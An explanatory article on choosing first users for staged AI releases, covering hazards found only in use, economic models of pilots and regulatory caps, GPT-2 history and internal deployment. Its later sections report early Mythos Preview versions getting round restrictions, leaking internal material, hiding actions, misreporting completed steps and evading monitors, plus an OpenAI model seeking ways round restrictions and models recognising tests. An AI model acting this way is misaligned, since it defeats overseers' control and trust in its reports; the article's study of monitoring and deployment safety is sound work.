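# Choosing the first users of an AI system whose hazards show only in use

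## Why some AI hazards appear only in use

Before offering a new AI system to anyone outside the company, developers test it with standard sets of questions, pay specialists to attack it (red teaming) and fix the faults they find. These tests miss some hazards, which appear only when people use the system on their own problems. This is one reason developers often begin with a small group of users, such as their own staff, a few invited companies, vetted professionals or a sample of customers.

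A *hazard learned through use* is a way an AI system can cause harm that testing before release did not reveal and that appears only when people use the system for real work. The *first users* are the people or organisations that receive a system before its developer makes it generally available. First users that are organisations are also called early deployment partners.

Researchers use a similar term, "unknown unknowns". *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies it to failures that have not surfaced in testing, and suggests counting a failure as new if no existing fix would have dealt with it. The line between unknown and known dangers is not sharp, because a developer that badly underestimates a danger is almost as unprepared for it as if it had not foreseen it at all. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on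 language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes both misuse that the company had not anticipated and misuse that it had anticipated but had not expected to be so common.

### Why tests miss them

The most obvious cause is scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a test set holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used language models answer billions a day. They estimated how likely a single question is to get a forbidden answer from a model, and found many questions for which the chance was tiny but not zero. A request for help with making chlorine gas can therefore fail every time in a small trial and succeed somewhere among the millions of attempts that follow. They forecast the risk at scale by extrapolating from the questions that came closest to succeeding. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86%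 of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But someone must first name the behaviour to look for, so the method can't estimate how often kinds of failure that nobody has thought of will occur.

Users are also more varied than testers. OpenAI prepared for political disinformation when it opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, and for malware with a later coding model. Its staff stopped hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of generated text because earlier influence campaigns had relied on long articles. A pilot with longer texts showed that the cap made little difference to rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk.

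Hazards also depend on what a system can access. An agent can delete a database, unlike a chatbot that only writes text, because it carries out a task over many steps with access to files, programs and the internet. Developers already know to look for deleted databases, leaked access keys and malicious software packages, but there are many less common failures. Li and colleagues took 5,001 recorded sessions of coding agents working on public software projects, picked out 1,033 that had scored poorly, and had a language model describe what went wrong in each. The descriptions fell into 538 clusters, or roughly one kind of failure for every two low-scoring sessions. The number depends on how finely the descriptions are sorted, but it suggests that developers have little hope of listing every failure in advance. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), reliability and safety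 depend on how a system interacts with changing infrastructure and with people, and a fixed benchmark keeps both constant.

People change their habits once they rely on a tool. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) mention the concern that programmers who rely on coding assistants grow overconfident and write less secure code. A tester who reads every line during a two-day trial will never produce that failure. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects a similar change in habits with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the developer Anthropic introduced in 2026. He argues, without measurements, that people give a more capable model more important work and watch it less, so its mistakes become rarer but each one does more harm.

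Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than it would in use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares this to the civil-service examinations of imperial China, in which the cleverest candidate would write the best essays on Confucian ethics. The essays would show that he knew what the examiners wanted, but not whether he believed what he wrote.

Better tests can close part of the gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast how often new models will misbehave, using about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. One experiment examined whether this simulation gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested than handcrafted questions do. The experiments left out conversations with attached files, and the paper treats agents that use tools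 heavily as an especially hard case because testers must also simulate the outside systems. Old conversations may also be an imperfect guide because, as Li and colleagues note, the tasks people bring to a system change over time.

A limited release also misses some hazards, even though it supplies real tools, real data and some real variety. It is much less likely to reveal rare events, because a small group generates few trials, and it reveals the effects of reliance only if it lasts long enough for users to form habits. A model that can recognise a test may also recognise a closely monitored trial. Li and colleagues note that beta testers' tasks may differ from those of later users, and that some failures may remain unseen however long the observation lasts.

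### Three reasons for a small first group

Developers restrict releases to learn about unknown hazards, but also to give defenders a head start against a known danger and to keep a known capability away from people who would misuse it. Announcements often don't distinguish between these purposes, even though each calls for different first users.

When the aim is to learn, the useful first users are people who reflect the full range of eventual customers and will report what goes wrong. A group of only experts will not make the mistakes that novices make.

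Giving some users a head start makes sense when a system has a *dual-use capability*, meaning one useful for both protection and attack, such as finding flaws in software. The right first users are then those who can repair the weaknesses attackers would exploit, whether or not they resemble ordinary customers. Anthropic followed this reasoning in Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to firms able to patch widely used software. A developer can widen access as repairs are completed, and can judge progress by counting them.

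Keeping a capability from people who would misuse it has no such natural end. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Pharmaceutical researchers gain a great deal from it and few other people do, but anyone who has it can use it to design toxins. The first users are people with a proven identity and a legitimate need, and they may remain the only users. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the general approach, in which the developer gives people controlled use of a system, prevents them from copying or altering it, and can vet each user and each purpose.

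One group can serve two of these purposes, but it will serve one of them badly. Security firms hunting for flaws will learn a lot about a model's ability to break into computers, but very little about what happens when an accounts department gives the same model its payroll files. A developer can therefore protect the world's browsers through a restricted release without learning what goes wrong in ordinary work.

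Partnership on AI brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) recommends that developers of the most advanced models first deploy them in limited, experimental settings to study their effects, a practice it calls external iteration. It lists identity and eligibility checks against misuse under a separate heading. The guidance describes this kind of iteration as an emerging and less explored safeguard, and does not claim to have established that it works.

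### The stages from internal use to general availability

In a *staged release*, the developer gives access to successively larger groups and makes a decision before moving from one group to the next. The conditions it sets in advance for that decision are the *stage gate*. The stages have established names. The last column below matches them approximately to the four release types that Partnership on AI distinguishes: closed development, research release, restricted API and hosted access, and open access. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and "hosted" means that the model stays on servers the provider controls.

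| Stage | Who uses the system | Nearest release type |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff, for real work, before or without outside release | Closed development |
| Limited preview | A small, chosen group outside the developer, for a time | Closed development, or restricted API and hosted access |
| Trusted access | Verified users, on a standing basis, with capabilities withheld from the public | Restricted API and hosted access |
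| General availability | Any ordinary customer | Restricted API and hosted access, or open access |

The stages do not always follow one another in order. Trusted access can run for years alongside general availability, with the public using a more restricted version of the same system. A research release, which demonstrates a concept or an experimental model, can fall outside the sequence. Partnership on AI's classification sorts releases mainly by how people reach the model, so a hosted preview for a few dozen companies and a hosted product for millions of customers can carry the same label. The classification is therefore little help in choosing first users, although Partnership on AI does advise developers with a phased plan to return to the guidance at each phase.

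### Collingridge's dilemma and the release of GPT-2

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people cannot easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then society has built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. He proposed a deliberate form of trial and error, introducing the technology in manageable steps, keeping its design flexible, and learning quickly while mistakes still do little damage. Releasing an AI system to a few users first follows this approach if the developer can still withdraw it.

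That condition fails once others have the model's files. Shevlane observes that a developer can withdraw a capability from a hosted system but cannot recall information it has already handed over. Attempts to restrict access to model files have a poor record. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the image generator Stable Diffusion was meant to begin as a hosted service, but its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaked 12 days later. Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to academics and others case by case, and Seger and colleagues report that the weights were on a public file-sharing network within about a week.

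Later writers often return to the early case of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. The company published four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) states that the aim was to leave time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the time served to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Staged release was therefore meant from the beginning both to learn about the models' effects and to give people time to prepare for them.

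OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and anyone could download each version when it appeared. It gave four university research groups early access to study the full model before its release. In August, OpenAI reported Cornell research in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. In November, it added that readers rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest model's at 6.72. The small difference made the company more willing to release the largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

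These findings came from studies the partners designed, so they resemble testing more than learning from use. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of actual misuse and conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. The lack of evidence counts for little here, because a developer cannot directly see what people do with a file on their own computers.

Other groups also limited how much time OpenAI gained from the delay. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one independent researcher announced that he had made his own copy and intended to publish it in open defiance. Other organisations made larger models public before OpenAI reached the last stage of its release.

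With GPT-3, OpenAI instead began to expand the group of users in stages. It kept the model on its own servers, started with a private beta, reviewed what customers planned to build and limited how much they could use. By March 2022 it had ended the waiting list, saying it had grown more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. Shevlane counts the GPT-3 release as an early example of structured access and adds that the motives were partly commercial.

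Since then, some of the search for harm has moved from before release to after it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people and would rely instead on its terms of service and monitoring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists monitoring as a requirement of both the generative AI profile from NIST, the American standards institute, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The more a developer relies on monitoring, the more it matters who is using the system when monitoring starts.

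The restricted releases of 2026 differ from GPT-2's in what the developer knew. OpenAI acted in 2019 out of general caution, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a specific danger it said it had found. Mowshowitz draws this contrast, and it is sound, but he also calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a developer at first kept from the public entirely, which overlooks GPT-3's private beta and the small GPT-2 that anyone could download. The Mythos Preview system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safety findings, describes a 24-hour review before wide internal use of an early version. Anthropic had never arranged such a review before, and did so to gain some assurance that the model would not damage its own infrastructure.

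## Deciding whether to release to a few users first

When a new system has passed its tests, its developer can offer it to every customer, offer it to a few, or hold it back for further study. With a limited release, customers who have to wait lose the benefits in the meantime, and the first users may suffer or cause harm that further study would have prevented. Since 2023 economists have built several models of this choice, some of which favour speed and others delay. The results differ mainly because the economists make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful, and about whether anyone can undo a release.

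### An example with two periods

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Full use of a system brings a benefit of 10 per period if the system is harmless and a loss of 140 if it is harmful. The developer believes there is a 10% chance that it is harmful. The example has two periods. The developer can change course between them, and withdrawing the system stops the harm.

On average, a period of full use is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 140 = −5. A developer that could learn nothing from the first period should therefore never release the system.

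Now suppose the developer releases to everyone and is certain to notice any harm. The first period is still worth −5. In the second, the developer keeps the system if it has proved harmless, which is worth 9 on average, and withdraws it otherwise. The total is 4, so releasing to everyone is better than never releasing, even though it looks reckless.

A pilot with 5% of normal use leads to a loss of only 0.25 in the first period, but it may not reveal the harm. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that users trigger a hazard that exists, recognise it and report it during a stage. It depends on who the first users are, how long they have the system and how they report problems. If the developer releases to everyone unless the pilot has revealed harm, the pilot is worth −0.25 + 9 − 14(1 − d). The last term is the average loss from releasing a harmful system whose harm the pilot did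 not reveal.

The developer could also spend the first period on more testing. The table gives that testing a 60% chance of finding the harm.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone, with harm certain to come to light | −5 | 9 | 4 |
| Pilot at 5% of full use, d = 0.9 | −0.25 | 7.6 | 7.35 |
| Test for another period, with a 60% chance of finding the harm | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

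Compared with full release, restricting use to 5% in the first period gives up 8.55 of expected benefit and avoids 13.30 of expected harm, a net gain of 4.75. The pilot is better than full release only if d, its chance of revealing the hazard, exceeds about 0.66, and better than never releasing only if d exceeds about 0.38.

If further testing and a pilot were equally likely to find the harm, testing would be slightly better because it causes no losses in the first period. But the pilot is better if its chance of finding the harm is only about two percentage points higher. That advantage should be easy to reach for hazards learned through use, which earlier tests have already missed.

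The result also depends on the developer's initial estimate of the chance of harm. If that chance were 5%, a period of full use would be worth 2.5 even without any learning. Full release would then total 12, compared with about 9.6 for a perfect pilot. A pilot therefore makes sense only if the developer suspects that immediate release would do more harm than good, or doubts that anyone would trace the harm once every customer had the system. In these sums, a 10% chance of losing 140 also counts as no worse than a certain loss of 14. A developer that fears the large loss more than that should accept a pilot that is less likely to detect the harm.

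### Learning from time or from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) argues for gradual adoption. Its model is an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and people learn this at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do.

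A sector should switch to the AI system when the extra output it gains now exceeds its expected loss. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back and the size of the damage. Sectors where little can go wrong therefore switch early, and the others follow as confidence grows.

In their illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8% by their formula. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the damage grows with the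 technology's power, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with such large future benefits.

Firms left to themselves adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy yet profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax can slow adoption but cannot change the order, so they suggest also barring the most dangerous sectors from using AI for a fixed time.

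The model schedules adoption over decades, so its timing is no guide for a preview that lasts weeks. Its order of adoption is more useful for choosing first users, since it favours those whose mistakes would do little damage and be easy to reverse. However, nobody in the model learns from the early adopters, so it gives no reason to prefer users who are good at revealing problems. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may in practice help people learn, or add to the risk.

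Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harm comes to light only if people use the technology. In his model, the chance of noticing harm equals the share of possible use that has begun, so delaying all use only postpones finding out whether the technology is harmful.

Let b be the benefit of full adoption per period, D the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the chance that it is harmful and δ the weight on the second period. When adoption is reversible, full adoption is worth

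b − μD + δ(1 − μ)b.

This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b / (D + δb). (Gans's manuscript of January 2024 has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoff formula gives a plus.) Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only when μ is below b/D. In the two-period example, b is 10, D is 150 and δ is 1, so learning raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from about 6.7% to 12.5%. The developer's 10% is between these two limits, which is why full release was worth 4 even though a single period of it was worth −5.

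Yet Gans finds no use for a pilot when adoption is reversible, because the best choice is always to release to everyone or to no one. Under his assumption, a 5% release has only a 5% chance of exposing the harm. If no harm appears, the chance that the system is harmful falls from 10% to about 9.5%, which is still too high for a full release, and the developer has lost 0.25 with no benefit.

Gans made this assumption for simplicity, but it underestimates how much a small group of users can reveal when a hazard is common. A fault that occurs once in a thousand tasks will occur many times among 50,000 customers, even if they are only 5% of the total. The assumption is more accurate for rare hazards.

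Gans also compares learning from use with "lab learning", in which researchers discover harm without any adoption. The table gives his results for first-period adoption under each, compared with adoption when learning is impossible. An optimist is a planner who would adopt the technology even without learning, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
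|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

The two papers therefore disagree mainly about where knowledge of AI's harms comes from. Lab learning works when a technology behaves the same way outside the lab. Gans expects it to work badly when people change what they do in response to the technology. For example, generative AI may at first make school assessment harder and discourage students, but later offer them personalised teaching. A study of the immediate effects would miss the later benefit and might delay something useful.

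Gans's assumption is a better fit for hazards discovered through use. A developer can still learn something by waiting, though, if competitors release similar systems and their customers run into similar problems.

A developer with good safeguards has less to gain from hurrying to learn about harms. Gans finds that when adoption is reversible, investing in ways to limit damage reduces the value of discovering harm early, because there is less harm left to avoid.

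### How much a small group can reveal

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, gives limited releases a larger role. In its model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or to a test group, and can then release it widely or withdraw it. A test with n users produces information with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to guarantee information. Because α lies between 0 and 1, the first few users add more to that probability than later ones do.

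If the expected benefit to society exceeds the expected harm, immediate release to everyone is best. Otherwise, some testing is always worthwhile, because the first few users provide a lot of information for very little harm. This result assumes that running a test has no fixed costs. Guerreiro and colleagues note that with such costs, some systems would be worth neither testing nor releasing.

The best size for the test depends heavily on κ. Suppose α is 0.5, the information settles whether the system is harmful, and the other numbers are those of the two-period example. If it takes the whole customer base to guarantee an answer, the best test includes 81% of customers and is worth 4.05, barely more than the 4 from full release. If a tenth of customers is enough, the best test includes exactly that tenth and is worth 8.5.

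Gans treats a period without bad news as mildly reassuring, but in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a test that produces no information doesn't change anyone's beliefs, and a worried regulator still refuses release. Which view is right depends on whether the users would have noticed and reported a problem. A pilot with no reported problems also provides little evidence about attackers who are waiting for the full release.

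Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of the testing they describe. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic chose the participants for their ability to patch software, while all users are identical in the paper's model. The model can help decide how many people should get access first, but not which people.

### Why a regulator might limit numbers instead of taxing harm

So far the decision-maker has counted the harm to everyone, but a developer acting in its own interest counts only the part it bears. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are at least as optimistic about their systems as the rest of society. Without outside intervention, such a developer tests on too many people and withdraws the system too rarely.

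Economists usually propose taxing harm to others, and Guerreiro and colleagues examine two such taxes. One is charged after the damage occurs and works like legal liability. It gives the right incentive if everyone agrees about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to owe little and goes ahead. Bankruptcy weakens the incentive further, since a company cannot pay more than it has.

The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, based on the harm the regulator expects. To set the right amount, it must also know the developer's beliefs, because they determine how much the developer expects to gain from testing and release. The regulator cannot observe these beliefs, and a developer could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is. A single tax rate for every developer avoids this problem, but the rate is right only for the average developer.

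A limit on the number of test users avoids the difficulty. Every developer in the model wants at least as many users as the regulator would allow, so each one releases to exactly that number, whatever it believes. After the test, the regulator either approves full release or orders withdrawal. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer who exceeded the limit would have the same effect, but it would in practice be a limit.

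In this argument, the regulator's beliefs determine what counts as good for society. If the regulator is too fearful, the same rule keeps a useful system from the public. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the risks, and courts can trace damage to its source. They see the American approach, which relies more on liability, as consistent with those conditions. The European Union's approach, with its bans and supervised testing, is closer to the rule they recommend.

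In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a regulator with less information. The developer learns in private as it expands a technology, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer can learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything at all. They find that the rule with the best worst-case result has a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge as the developer expands, and a hard limit on expansion.

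Without a further charge, the developer remains free to respond to bad news. It always wants to go at least as far as the regulator, so any news bad enough to stop the developer would also stop the regulator. The hard limit guards against "weak optimism", in which the developer is just hopeful enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. This can easily happen when harms are rare and severe, because confidence grows a little with every month that passes without a disaster.

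The limit's drawback is that it also stops a developer with excellent news, because the regulator cannot tell strong optimism from weak. If the regulator is also learning, Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend moving the limit only when the regulator's own beliefs change. For a staged release, their result suggests capping the number of users, letting the developer stop early without a penalty, and not raising the cap on the developer's assurances alone.

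All three papers call their remedies regulatory sandboxes, but they mean different things by the term. Acemoglu and Lensman let the less dangerous sectors use the technology and keep the others out until a set date. Guerreiro and colleagues limit the number of people in a test. Koh and Sanguanmoo let a developer expand freely up to a ceiling. Someone who proposes a sandbox for a new AI system should therefore specify whether it restricts the kind of use, the number of users or the total scale.

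### When a release cannot be undone

The two-period example assumed that withdrawal stops the harm. Suppose instead that everyone who receives the system in the first period keeps it, whatever the developer learns. Full release then loses 5 in each period, for a total of −10. The pilot's value at d = 0.9 falls only from 7.35 to 6.72, because a harmful system caught in the pilot keeps harming only 5% of users. The pilot now beats full release at any detection probability, and beats never releasing once d exceeds about 0.39.

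The pilot loses this advantage if the system leaks to the public, as LLaMA's weights did. If a leak is certain, the developer cannot act on what it finds, and the pilot is worth −5.25. If the developer can always withdraw the system unless it leaks, a pilot with d = 0.9 is better than never releasing only when the chance of a leak is below about 58%.

A pilot also fails when harm does not depend on the number of users. Gans assumes that damage grows in proportion to use, as do Guerreiro and colleagues, but one person who gets help making a toxin might do as much damage as a million users. If a single first user could cause the full loss of 140, the pilot's first period would be worth −13.55, and even a detection probability of 1 would leave the total at −4.55. A small group gives little protection against this danger unless the developer chooses and supervises its members carefully.

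Gans finds a use for partial adoption when early adopters cannot go back. An optimist holds some users back in case bad news arrives, while a mild pessimist lets a few in to find out whether the fears are justified. Guerreiro and colleagues assume a stricter form of irreversibility, in which the release decision is final. A test then has no value because nobody can act on the result, and their regulator permits release only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

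*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. A developer learns by doing as it expands, and by waiting while it stays at the same scale. Expansion is irreversible, so learning by doing risks committing society to something dangerous. Waiting avoids that risk but postpones the benefits.

Some harms appear only when many people use a system for a long time. Overreliance is probably one of them. A long trial with ten people could miss it, and so could a week with ten million customers.

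Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far the developer may expand in each period and resets the cap as new information arrives. They prove that, in their model, this gives the best worst-case result, whatever the developer privately learns. A developer that expands more slowly than the cap allows does so to keep the option of stopping at a smaller scale, and its caution also benefits the regulator.

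A regulator also has no reason to abandon the speed limit halfway through. That matters because a developer that expects the regulator to give way later may change its behaviour now to influence the next decision. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the rules with the best worst-case result, only the speed limit has this property, provided the technology can expand in a finite number of steps.

They leave open where the limits should be and who should set and enforce them. They also point out that slower expansion gives people time to develop defences, and that including these in the model doesn't change its conclusion. A speed limit can therefore serve two of the purposes of a small first group: learning about unknown hazards and giving defenders a head start.

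### Why an organisation would agree to go first

An organisation invited to try a new system has to decide whether to accept, and its reasons differ from the developer's. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. The paper is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. Tewari works at an AI-focused investment firm and discloses a possible financial interest.

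Full deployment earns money at once, but it ties a firm to an installation that may benefit from only part of later improvements. Waiting lets the firm see how good AI becomes before paying for it. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the firm learns how to choose tasks, prepare data and check results, and it can still decide not to deploy.

A pilot is better than waiting if the skills it builds add more to the expected value of the later decision than the pilot costs. In Tewari's illustration, a firm that waits will deploy only if AI becomes 2.5 times as useful as it is today. A pilot raises the firm's capability by half, which lowers that threshold to about 1.7 times. If the firm expects AI to become 1.8 times as useful and its installation would capture only 20% of the improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If the installation would capture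 80%, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and the pilot is no longer the best choice.

Greater uncertainty about AI's progress makes both piloting and waiting more attractive, because the firm can decline to deploy if progress is disappointing. Faster expected progress can do the same if the installed system would be hard to upgrade. Firms may therefore be eager to pilot a system but slow to commit to it.

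That eagerness helps a developer find volunteers, but it doesn't ensure that they will look for hazards. The firm in Tewari's model gains from learning about its own work but not from reporting dangers to the developer, and it doesn't weigh the harm its use of the system could do to bystanders who haven't agreed to the risk.

Tewari also distinguishes a pilot from a small production rollout. A firm can learn much about data access and staff training from a trial that involves no real customers, but such a trial would expose few of the hazards that show only in use. He advises firms to decide beforehand which observable results would lead them to deploy and which would make them stop. A developer needs to know those conditions before it counts the firm as a first user, because the firm may not plan to do any real work with the system until the pilot is over.

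## Starting with the developer's own staff

A developer's own employees are usually the first to use a new AI system. Internal deployment is therefore the first choice of users in a staged release, although developers have not always treated it as a choice. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of serious problems that emerged only after internal use had begun.

### What employees can and cannot reveal

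Employees are convenient first users because the developer controls their working environment and can record their sessions, ask them what happened and cut off their access at once. Employees also know what to look for. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risk that Mythos Preview might act against the company's wishes, counts staff as a safeguard. They check the model's work for its usual mistakes, such as insecure code and overstated research results, whereas a customer might install the same code without checking it.

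Employees' technical expertise makes them a poor stand-in for ordinary customers. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and similar technical work. They also share one company's software and habits, so a developer learns little from them about what would happen in a hospital or a town hall.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests how a narrow range of work can hide a hazard. Researchers trained a misbehaving model to test the company's pre-release assessment, which failed to expose it. The model misbehaved in conditions that Anthropic considers plausible in real use, but the work its staff were doing at the time would not have set it off, though a new tool could have changed that. The company's monitoring did recognise the bad behaviour when it occurred, so the problem was that the staff's work was not varied enough to trigger it.

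Employees may also want to keep a model that helps them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview. People who benefit that much may tolerate odd behaviour that an outsider would report. Any reports they do make go to an employer that hopes to sell the technology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls internal users' reports of the model's strengths and weaknesses "inherently subjective".

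Staff access to valuable systems makes some failures worse. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that employees often use versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models designed to comply with any request. Such a model may be able to read private code, change experimental software and start training runs. Anthropic lists things a model with that kind of access might do, including distorting safety research, leaving hidden flaws in code and corrupting the data used to train later models. It judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

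Limiting use to a few staff gives little protection here, because even one session could damage systems that every later customer will depend on. Restricting what the model can access helps more.

### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff use a new model as soon as its training results looked good enough. With Mythos Preview, wide internal use began on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review. Until then, only a small test group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of the tools that let a model act on the company's computers. Specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Research leaders reviewed the specialists' joint recommendation before lifting the restriction.

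In some of the assessments, another model put Mythos Preview through simulated situations. In others, security specialists tested whether it would steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Researchers also examined a version they had altered to make it less aware of being tested. The assessment closest to real use replayed a week of prompts that employees had given to coding agents.

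The reviewers found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing unwanted goals, and they recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal the weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It also sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted proofs it had identified as wrong.

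During internal use, Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents. Early versions got round restrictions to reach resources the company had withheld, made internal material public and shut down other people's work. On rare occasions they tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no separate hidden aim. Nearly all the incidents, including all the most severe, involved versions earlier than the final model.

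Automated monitoring of internal use gave a rough idea of how rare such behaviour was:

| Behaviour | Share of the model's responses |
|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction | Below 0.01% |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Below 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty | Below 0.0002% |
| Putting confidential material where outsiders could reach it | Below 0.0002% |

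These figures count only what the monitor recognised, but they help explain why a short review would miss the problem. If a model tries to get round a restriction in one response out of 10,000, someone who reads 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of seeing no attempts.

Staff noticed a milder form of the same behaviour without the monitor's help. Their clearest complaint about the final model was that it kept working on a task when it should have waited for a person. Outside partners in small trials reported no serious incidents. That is weak evidence that outside use was safer, because the partners may have used the model less or had fewer ways of noticing trouble.

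Anthropic states that the review did not catch the most concerning behaviour, and that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first gave the model to staff. The automated tester struggled to imitate the very long work sessions that worried the company most, and rare behaviour takes many sessions to appear. The one-day deadline encouraged reviewers to concentrate on blatant failures, and the small test group could try only a limited variety of work.

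That last difficulty is hard to avoid in a review meant to restrict access. Replaying old prompts probably helped little, because employees had written them for a less capable model. Anthropic attributes the new risk mainly to the model's greater abilities and the new uses they made possible. Its staff had begun to give Mythos Preview wider permissions and supervise it less closely, and Mowshowitz expects users generally to do the same.

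### Watching what staff do with the model

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) conclude that testing before deployment can no longer be the main means of control. They would rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident procedures and repeated authorisation. The case supports them, since a day of expert review missed problems that appeared during ordinary work. But a developer that relies on monitoring has to test it as carefully as the model.

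Anthropic monitored its staff's use mainly with an older model that read much of the traffic afterwards. Further filters discarded most of the model's alarms, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. In one small test, Anthropic inserted five sessions from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, and the filters passed on four of them. A staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring. The current monitor caught most of the moderately sophisticated attacks but almost none of those that used the best strategy.

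The filters also dropped two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of running jobs. Anthropic thinks this happened because it had designed the filters to look for more dangerous behaviour. A developer hoping to learn about unknown hazards should therefore also have people read a random sample of sessions, since filters built around known dangers will miss some unexpected ones.

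Anthropic's staff report strange behaviour on an internal messaging channel and then decide how thoroughly to investigate it. They are less likely to investigate rare failures that have no clear path to a major incident. This is a sensible way to ration time, but it can leave a new hazard unexplored until it does more damage. Anthropic has not measured how well these investigations work.

### OpenAI's pause

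OpenAI had a similar experience with a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that limited internal use exposed failures its existing tests had missed. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

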